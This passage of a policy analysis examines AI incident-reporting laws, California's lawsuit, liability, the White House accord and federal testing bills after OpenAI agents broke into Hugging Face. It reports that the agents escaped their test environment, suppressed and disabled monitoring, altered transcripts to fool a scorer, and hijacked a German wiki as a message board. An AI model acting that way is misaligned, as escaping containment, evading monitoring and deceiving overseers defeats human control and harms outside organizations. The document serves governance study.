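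The definition also assumes a single system, but these agents were a loose group. Some read the message board and refused to take part, and others interfered with each other. Switching off one agent would not have stopped the rest, though OpenAI could stop them all because they ran on its computers. An escaped group with its own computers would come much closer to meeting the definition.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) had already concluded that the laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

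### Who had to be told

Reporting laws differ in what they count as an incident and how long the developer has to report it.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": three of the four categories require actual harm, at least bodily injury; the fourth covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
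| New York's RAISE Act | The same four categories | 72 hours | Not in force until January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary Code sets five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | In force, but without fines until August 2 |

OpenAI made its public announcement two days after its alarm, sooner than any of these fixed deadlines except California's 24 hours, which applies only when death or serious injury is imminent. The definitions of a reportable incident mattered more than the deadlines. OpenAI's team saw an agent reach the internet against its instructions in late May. If California had required developers to report this, the report would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An official who read it could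 at least have asked whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its part in the attack, and a spokesperson said OpenAI had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities. The company also reported the break-in to the European Union's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In California, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Pho's article in Mission Local.

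### Why state law may not have required a report

Nobody had been killed or injured, so only the fourth category could apply. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each one open to dispute.

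On deception, they noted that the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task, and that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's findings on altered transcripts, which came out a month later, make deception much easier to argue. But the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program, and it isn't obvious that this counts as subverting their developer's monitoring.

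The statute's exception for evaluations is narrower than some news reports suggested. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. ExploitGym tests hacking, and OpenAI had not set it up to see whether agents would deceive the company or attack a stranger. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nonetheless describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running.

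Arnold and Llerena thought catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI has since provided an argument for the other side by calling the break-in a "warning shot" and saying that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The state gave its view on August 10, more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their reports. It might have decided differently with those reports, which suggests a problem with the law, because officials need the facts about an incident to decide whether the company must disclose them.

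Even a required report might have been of little use. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. They propose requiring reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows, and of other events that reveal unexpected abilities or failed safeguards. Under their proposal, a developer could send a brief notice first and the details once it had contained the problem, and officials could update the rules and demand further information. For a fuller investigation, METR would want to be able to run every model involved and interview staff, among other things, according to The Decoder.

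European law seems to have worked better in this case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and OpenAI appears to have read the duty narrowly. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May. The European Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the incident. OpenAI said its agents had used the library for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit.

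Accounts conflict about whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a disused German website and used it as a message board. Euractiv wrote that the company had not reported it, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission's confirmation that it had. The Commission has withheld the filing date, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported in time.

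In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has already had to disclose its worst incident has less to lose from stricter rules, and may want its rivals to carry the same burden.

Reports can buy time only if a smaller incident comes before the disaster and somebody acts on it. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the break-in "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

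### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. A coalition of state attorneys general had demanded more information from OpenAI in August, and Bonta's office had subpoenaed it at the end of September.

The suit relies on two general laws that are much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The alleged nuisance is the danger that developing such models without adequate safeguards poses to the public and critical infrastructure.

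According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled people about its practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, outsiders knew of about a third of the incidents, and investigators learned of the rest through subpoena power rather than a disclosure law.

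Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He is also asking for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far higher if it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. A court order could do more than penalties to slow development, because a judge could require particular safeguards before OpenAI continued certain tests or training. This would give California something like a power to block that work, though only after a successful lawsuit.

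OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new system for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the court had not yet ruled on the allegations.

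The deception claim gives published safety promises some legal force, but it may also lead companies to promise less. A developer that had said almost nothing about its safeguards would be harder to accuse of misleading anyone, though it could still face the nuisance claim.

### How liability could delay a dangerous system

The prospect of being sued after an accident could lead a company to delay releasing a system. Suppose a company would earn an extra $200 million by releasing an agent now instead of in three months. Its staff think the agent, if released now, would have a 2 percent chance of causing an accident costing other people $20 billion. Three more months of work would reduce that chance to 0.5 percent.

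The expected damage is $400 million if the company releases the agent now (2 percent of $20 billion) and $100 million if it waits. Waiting avoids $300 million in expected damage and costs $200 million in profit. A company that cared only about money, and knew it would have to pay for any accident in full, would wait.

This kind of liability meets the selectivity premise without anyone having to define a dangerous model. For a translation program with almost no chance of causing such an accident, waiting three more months would save the company nothing, so it would release the program at once. Liability also seems to meet the timing premise, because the company would owe the same damages if the agent escaped during training. That gives it a reason to be careful before release, however the law defines "deploy".

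But liability encourages companies to take the cheapest adequate precaution, which may not be a delay. OpenAI found that using the setup and instructions from its public ChatGPT product could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the ExploitGym test. Running its monitors on the test would also have helped. A company worried about damages would probably have taken both precautions, to Hugging Face's benefit, and still kept its next model on schedule.

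The calculation also depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer that sincerely but wrongly puts the chance of an accident at one in a million has no financial reason to wait.

### When the threat of damages is too weak

The company in the example would wait only if it expected to pay the full amount, and promptly. In general it will wait if

q × d × (p₁ − p₂) × min(H, A) > G

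Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of an accident now and after the delay, H is the harm, and A is the most the company could pay. q is the chance that the victims win, d is a factor that reduces the cost of payments made years later, and G is the profit lost by waiting. In the example, the left side is $300 million when the company pays everything at once, and G is $200 million. The following table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

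| What changes | Expected damages avoided by waiting | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 million | Waits |
| It can pay only $10 billion | $150 million | Releases now |
| Victims win only half the time | $150 million | Releases now |
| It pays six years later and discounts future costs by 10 percent a year | About $169 million | Releases now |

A company can't pay more than it is worth, which is the most serious problem for the argument that lawsuits could delay uncontrollable systems. If such a system did $10 trillion of damage, a developer worth $500 billion could pay at most a twentieth of it. Its owners would lose the same amount whether the damage was $500 billion or $10 trillion. A bad enough catastrophe might also leave no courts to hear the case.

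The source of the Hugging Face attack was unusually easy to prove because OpenAI traced it to its own agents and admitted it. The RubyGems incident is probably more typical. Outside researchers accused the agents of looking for flaws to exploit, and the company, which had the best records, said it could not confirm this. A victim who can't show whose agent did the damage can't recover anything, and this is harder to show if the agent has altered its own records. Even when the source is clear, the victim may have to prove that the developer was careless.

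Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. California filed its suit four months after the break-in. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model than the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took part in the attack. OpenAI may release several more models before a court reaches a judgment.

### Insurance and penalties for near misses

Compulsory insurance would deal with part of this. A developer might have to buy cover for $50 billion of damage before training or using a model above some level of capability. It would feel the cost immediately, through the premium, instead of years later. An insurer would want evidence of safety before setting a price, and a developer that nobody would insure would have to wait, so private insurers would have something like a veto. But they have little experience to base a price on, and may refuse everyone or guess. No insurer could cover the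 worst outcomes, so a government would have to decide who bore the rest of the risk.

The law could also penalize near misses, in which a dangerous failure happens to do little harm. Suppose one escape in a hundred would cause $100 billion of damage and the developer could pay only $20 billion. The developer would have no financial reason to take the other $80 billion into account. A penalty of $800 million for each escape, harmful or not, would give it one, since a hundred such penalties add up to $80 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. California's nuisance claim somewhat resembles a penalty for a near miss, because it concerns the danger to the public more than the modest harm to Hugging Face.

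But a company facing an $800 million penalty has a strong reason to hide an escape, or not to look for one. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some of their reports so that the law doesn't punish them for uncovering problems. A legislature could combine the two approaches by setting a much lower penalty for incidents that a company reports promptly than for those it conceals. That would work only if officials had a fair chance of discovering concealed incidents, for example through whistleblowers or outside examiners based at the company.

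### What slowed down afterwards

OpenAI slowed some of its research after the break-in. In its first disclosure on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it was tightening controls on its computers "at the cost of research velocity". It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its newest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while staff tested safeguards on a smaller scale, and some other research was slowly resuming. OpenAI said the work had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, but did not say how long the largest run would be delayed.

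The pause is better evidence of delay than anything the disclosure laws have produced so far. It came during training and affected OpenAI's most advanced models, as the timing and selectivity premises require. The company spent the time on security and alignment, and it also made some permanent changes. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

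No law ordered the pause, and it is hard to say how much transparency contributed. OpenAI's own monitoring had found the problem, and the company had good reason to fear another attack on its network whether or not the public knew. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and public scrutiny would make a quick restart harder. The pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra that autumn and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

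Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. Euractiv reported that the heads of several leading laboratories agreed in mid-September to strengthen their safety efforts, after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination. Later that month, the companies took some of these promises to the White House.

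## The White House accord

California, Illinois and the European Union set legal requirements for frontier developers, but in 2026 the US federal government asked the companies for promises instead. The promises address many of the same subjects as the state laws, including internal controls and outside audits, so comparing the two helps to show what legal force adds.

### Early access for the government

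On June 2, President Trump signed the first of the two main documents, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It mostly concerns defending computers against hackers, but its third section sets up a review of powerful models before release. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

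The rest is voluntary. A developer may ask officials whether a model still in development is covered. It may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners". It may also work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access partly to protect critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out any mandatory license or approval.

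The 30 days need not delay a release. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1 and plans to test it until April 10 before giving it to partners. If officials get access on March 11, they have their full 30 days and the release is still on time. A developer that was ready sooner would have to wait, but only if it had agreed to. The developer's own researchers can use the model throughout.

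The review also selects models by hacking skill. An uncontrollable system would probably need that skill, so the tests might well identify it. But they could miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at deceiving and persuading people.

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government would not publish it, although only the tests and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a review has ever delayed a launch.

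Some people doubted that companies could really refuse. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly urged Meta in June to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google had done. A month later, Hess (2026) still listed whether the review was truly voluntary as an open question in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. A company that wants government contracts or fears stricter rules may cooperate without any legal duty, but that pressure lasts only as long as officials choose to apply it.

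### Six companies and four layers

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task, while the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. An executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI. That definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people, so even a spam filter could count.

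The accord itself concerns frontier models. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of its text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
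2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer satisfies the timing premise fairly well because it applies during training. Its clause on hacking responds to that summer's incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all of which signed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

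On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
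| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates are useful because anyone can check whether a company has announced a plan or named an auditor. But there is no deadline for the auditor to finish, and a company can meet every date in the table without postponing a training run or a release.

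### What a penalty would add

The accord sets no penalties, names nobody to enforce it, and gives no official the power to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring has failed, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but the company may keep using and selling the model in the meantime.

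California's and Illinois's laws don't let officials stop a release either, so the main difference is that a state attorney general can sue. We can estimate how much that matters with some invented numbers. Suppose an auditor recommends three more weeks of work before a release, and the delay would cost the company $50 million in profit. If the company ignores the advice and the public finds out, it would lose $100 million in business. Assume that any fine is certain once the breach becomes known.

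| Rule | Chance that the breach becomes known | Expected cost of ignoring the auditor | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise | 20% | $20 million | Releases now |
| A law with a $1 million fine | 20% | $20.2 million | Releases now |
| A law with a $600 million fine | 20% | $140 million | Waits |
| A promise | 60% | $60 million | Waits |

A $1 million fine, the most California can impose for one violation, barely changes the result, while a $600 million fine, the European maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue, changes it completely. The last row shows that publicity might be enough without any fine. But the accord sends the auditor's findings to the board, and none of its four layers requires the company to publish them.

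Even a law with small fines has advantages over the accord. SB 53 applies to every developer above its thresholds, and a company can't withdraw from it. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, though both signed the European Union's Code of Practice. A state attorney general can also subpoena records.

The accord may still have some unintended legal force. If a company publicly promised an outside audit and then never hired an auditor, a state could accuse it of deceiving the public, as California has accused OpenAI.

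### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The White House tried this before, in July 2023, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, for instance, to test their systems before release, report publicly on what the systems could and couldn't do, and protect the weights, or parameters, of unreleased models. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

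In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score the sixteen companies on the eight commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

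These scores measure public evidence of compliance, not compliance itself. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, and companies have good reason not to describe their defenses in detail. A high score might also reflect work that a company would have done without any promise. The study has no comparison group of similar companies that promised nothing, so it cannot show whether the promises led to the work. Its clearest finding is that the public often could not tell whether companies had kept their word. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish verifiable accounts of how they meet their commitments.

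This matters for the accord because five of its six signatories, all except xAI, also made the 2023 commitments. I expect the companies to meet most of the deadlines that outsiders can easily check, such as hiring an auditor, but to provide much less evidence of whether the controls work.

But we can't tell from the earlier record whether a company would hold back a valuable model if an auditor objected. Under the 2023 commitments, companies agreed to test their models but not to delay release if the results were bad. Since then, AI agents have escaped from a laboratory's test and broken into another company, and a state has sued a developer over it. Companies now have more reason to take precautions, but they are also competing for far more money.

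### The case for and against voluntary action

The June order presents light regulation as one reason for America's lead in AI, and promises not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". At the signing of the accord, the vice president, JD Vance, praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

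The best argument for this approach is speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas Illinois's audit duty doesn't begin until January 2028. They can also revise their standards without waiting for a legislature. A company may also be more willing to show officials an alarming test result if those officials can't use it to punish the company.

The administration did not present the accord as a way to slow AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". If he is right, the accord could speed up AI development by reassuring customers. Some critics expect disclosure laws to have the same effect.

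Critics reply that companies police themselves least well when they have the most to lose by stopping. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". On the day of the signing, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory, leaving no stronger measure ready to follow.

Others had already objected to the secrecy of the June framework. In September, 28 organizations, from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped to lead. They accepted that some details might have to stay confidential, but wanted the government to publish the standards and explain how the reviews worked. They argued that early access could let officials restrict what the public may use, and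 that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. They also argued that members of Congress needed to see the framework to write a law based on it.

The letter did not ask for mandatory rules, but the secrecy it complained about is a serious problem for a voluntary system. Without fines, a company's main reason to keep its word is the chance that somebody will notice if it doesn't. When the standards are secret, customers and journalists can't tell whether a company has met them.

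### Who inside a company can stop a model?

A proposal from October 2026 asks companies for one more voluntary step. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that people lose control of AI by giving it away, one decision at a time, in organizations where nobody is in a position to refuse. They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier systems to answer three questions in public:

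- Who inside the organization can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A company could answer with a paragraph about its commitment to safety. To prevent this, Rosenbacke and colleagues require four things in every answer: a named person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never tested its stop should say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't want to rank companies by how often they stop. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative.

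The Hugging Face break-in shows what such records might add. They would cover releases and also earlier decisions, such as which incidents the company classed as minor. A named person would have had to sign any decision to treat the agents' internet access in May as minor, and the record would show who had objected. The public would see a summary, while the objectors' names would stay with a supervisor so that junior staff could speak up safely.

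The proposal has three stages. In the first, a company publishes its answers on its own. In the second, a contract would give an outsider the power to stop a model, and in the third, a law would make the arrangement permanent. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for the first stage now, because they think it puts the first company to act at little disadvantage. Rivals overtake a company that pauses alone. Publishing the name of the person who could order a pause reveals how a company makes decisions, but it doesn't expose technical secrets or require the company to slow down. They acknowledge that publishing brings some administrative burden and reputational harm.

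This seems right for the name alone, since a rival gains almost nothing from learning that a particular executive can halt a training run. But the first stage also includes publishing two "clocks", the time a company takes to build a system and the time it takes to check it. If a company reports that it built its latest model in 60 days and checked it in 20, its rivals may cut their own checks to keep up. Giving the exact figures privately to a supervisor might be safer, as with reports on internal use.

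The legal risk is also larger than the paper's "administrative and reputational cost" suggests. If a model caused harm after an executive had overruled a warning, the victims' lawyers could use the company's own record to identify whom to question. A rival that kept no such record would be harder to sue. The legal risk could make the company keeping the record more careful, which is part of the purpose, but its lawyers would probably advise it to wait until another company had started keeping one.

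Rosenbacke and colleagues support their strategy with a study of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. They found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This shows that such a rule can spread, but not how often it does, because a list of established mechanisms leaves out those that one company tried and the others ignored.

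The larger difficulty is that if the named executive halts a model for six weeks while rivals continue, the company loses six weeks, whether or not it has published anything. Disclosure avoids the first-mover disadvantage because it doesn't slow the company down, so by itself it can't postpone an uncontrollable system. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't asking anyone to slow down.

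Publishing the names of those who can stop a model could make a later delay more likely. An executive whose name is public may find it harder to ignore a warning, and a regulator who wants a pause would know whom to call. Publication might also reveal that only a chief executive under pressure to release a model can stop it, which would give the board a reason to give someone else that power too. Under the accord's fourth layer, a board committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes problems, but the layer does not specify whether the committee can halt training or a release. The companies could settle that when their committees meet in January.

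## Federal proposals to test models before release

The White House accord leaves testing to the companies that signed it. On September 29, 2026, the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make reviews of frontier models mandatory. He requested unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

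Other bills, and proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI, show what a compulsory test might involve. Whether such a test could slow development depends mostly on whether anyone can block a model that does badly and what happens if the test isn't finished on time.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on July 23 and lists no later step. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

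The bill covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it imposes greater duties on larger companies.

- Every such developer publishes a report when it releases a model, and tells the government about serious incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also publishes a safety framework and hires a yearly auditor, much as in Illinois.
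- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a private verifier licensed by the government.

The verifier has a broader job than the Illinois auditor. It judges whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, both for models the company sells and for those it uses internally. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore accept a fairly dangerous model if it expected large enough benefits, such as cures for diseases.

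The verifier reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough. The company doesn't have to wait for this process before releasing a model, so it could put one on sale in April and receive the verifier's first report on it in September.

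A separate section of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, so it can include a model evading its developer's control. The first order is provisional and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

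This power goes further than anything in the state laws because it applies before release. An order also normally covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a company couldn't get around it by using the suspended model to produce a successor.

But the government must show adequate evidence for the order. An honest examiner of a very capable system may well find the evidence inconclusive, and the company could then proceed. The bill delays systems that officials can show to be dangerous, and there are fewer of these than systems whose safety is hard to show.

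The verifiers would also start late, although the emergency power has no similar waiting period. If the bill became law in March 2027, officials would have until about September to write the licensing rules. If they licensed the first verifier that December, the largest companies would have until December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029.

In the meantime, officials would depend heavily on incident reports. The bill sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which include loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Unlike California's law, this rule would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

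### Bills in the Senate

A Senate bill that Warner introduced before the September one would have the National Security Agency do the testing. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the agency a model's weights at least 21 days before offering the model commercially. A developer that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, without a compute threshold. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model, but it would also leave developers less sure whether the law applied to them.

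Josh Hawley of Missouri preferred to have the Department of Energy test models. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a mandatory testing program that the department would have to set up within 90 days, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that did not take part.

For a few weeks in September 2026, it seemed that the Senate might agree on AI legislation. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol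 Hill*). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described two more proposals, Kennedy's "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, but reported that senators were doubtful any of the proposals would advance.

The bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz objected the same day.

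### Why Anthropic asked for a power to block

Anthropic had supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains the earlier position as a response to uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but didn't know what form they would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write a more precise law.

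Amodei thinks the evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He expects that biological risks may follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own soon after that. The essay compares frontier models to airplanes, cars and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. It proposes a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a release.

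This is roughly the path that defenders of SB 53 hope for. But Amodei relies on Anthropic's experience with its own model, and his essay doesn't cite any of the reports that companies file under state law.

Anthropic (2026) published the details in a framework alongside the essay. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the European Union's and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

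Each developer would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would publish a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would then examine the developer's most capable models and unredacted reports, and publish its own opinion.

Anthropic offers several ways to give these findings force and doesn't settle on one. In the main option, a government agency could act in any of four situations:

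1. The company hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the company or forbid it to deploy more models until the problem was corrected. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, the law might require the agency to go to court first, or bar it from acting on its own view of the risk.

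The third situation matters most for delay because it removes a company's incentive to rush or obstruct its evaluator. A company that gives its evaluator five days to do five weeks of work has broken the rules, whatever the evaluator finds.

The framework still has gaps. It doesn't require a favorable evaluation before each release, so a model can reach the market before the agency acts. If an evaluator has plenty of time and still can't tell whether a model would accept correction, that doesn't count as a violation. The framework also doesn't make clear whether a ban on deployment would stop the company's own researchers from using the model. Amodei has since proposed a mandatory waiting period before a company uses a new model to help build the next one.

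### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI had published a different plan on June 2, eight days before Anthropic's. The best-known analysis of it, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), has almost the same title, so the plan is easy to misattribute. The analysis, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, reprints OpenAI's proposals with Khan's comments and criticisms.

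OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

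OpenAI says it chose this design to let companies keep improving their products through frequent releases and to avoid making a single institution the gatekeeper. Khan accepts that keeping a government censor from standing between a company and its customers is a legitimate aim, but thinks the plan removes the system's only way to block a release. A company can still release a model after a warning is published, and suing it after a catastrophe doesn't undo the damage.

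In September, OpenAI also backed part of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, endorsed the bill's independent audits at a meeting with lawmakers. We can't infer from this whether OpenAI would accept the bill's emergency orders.

The following table compares the four proposals whose terms are clearest.

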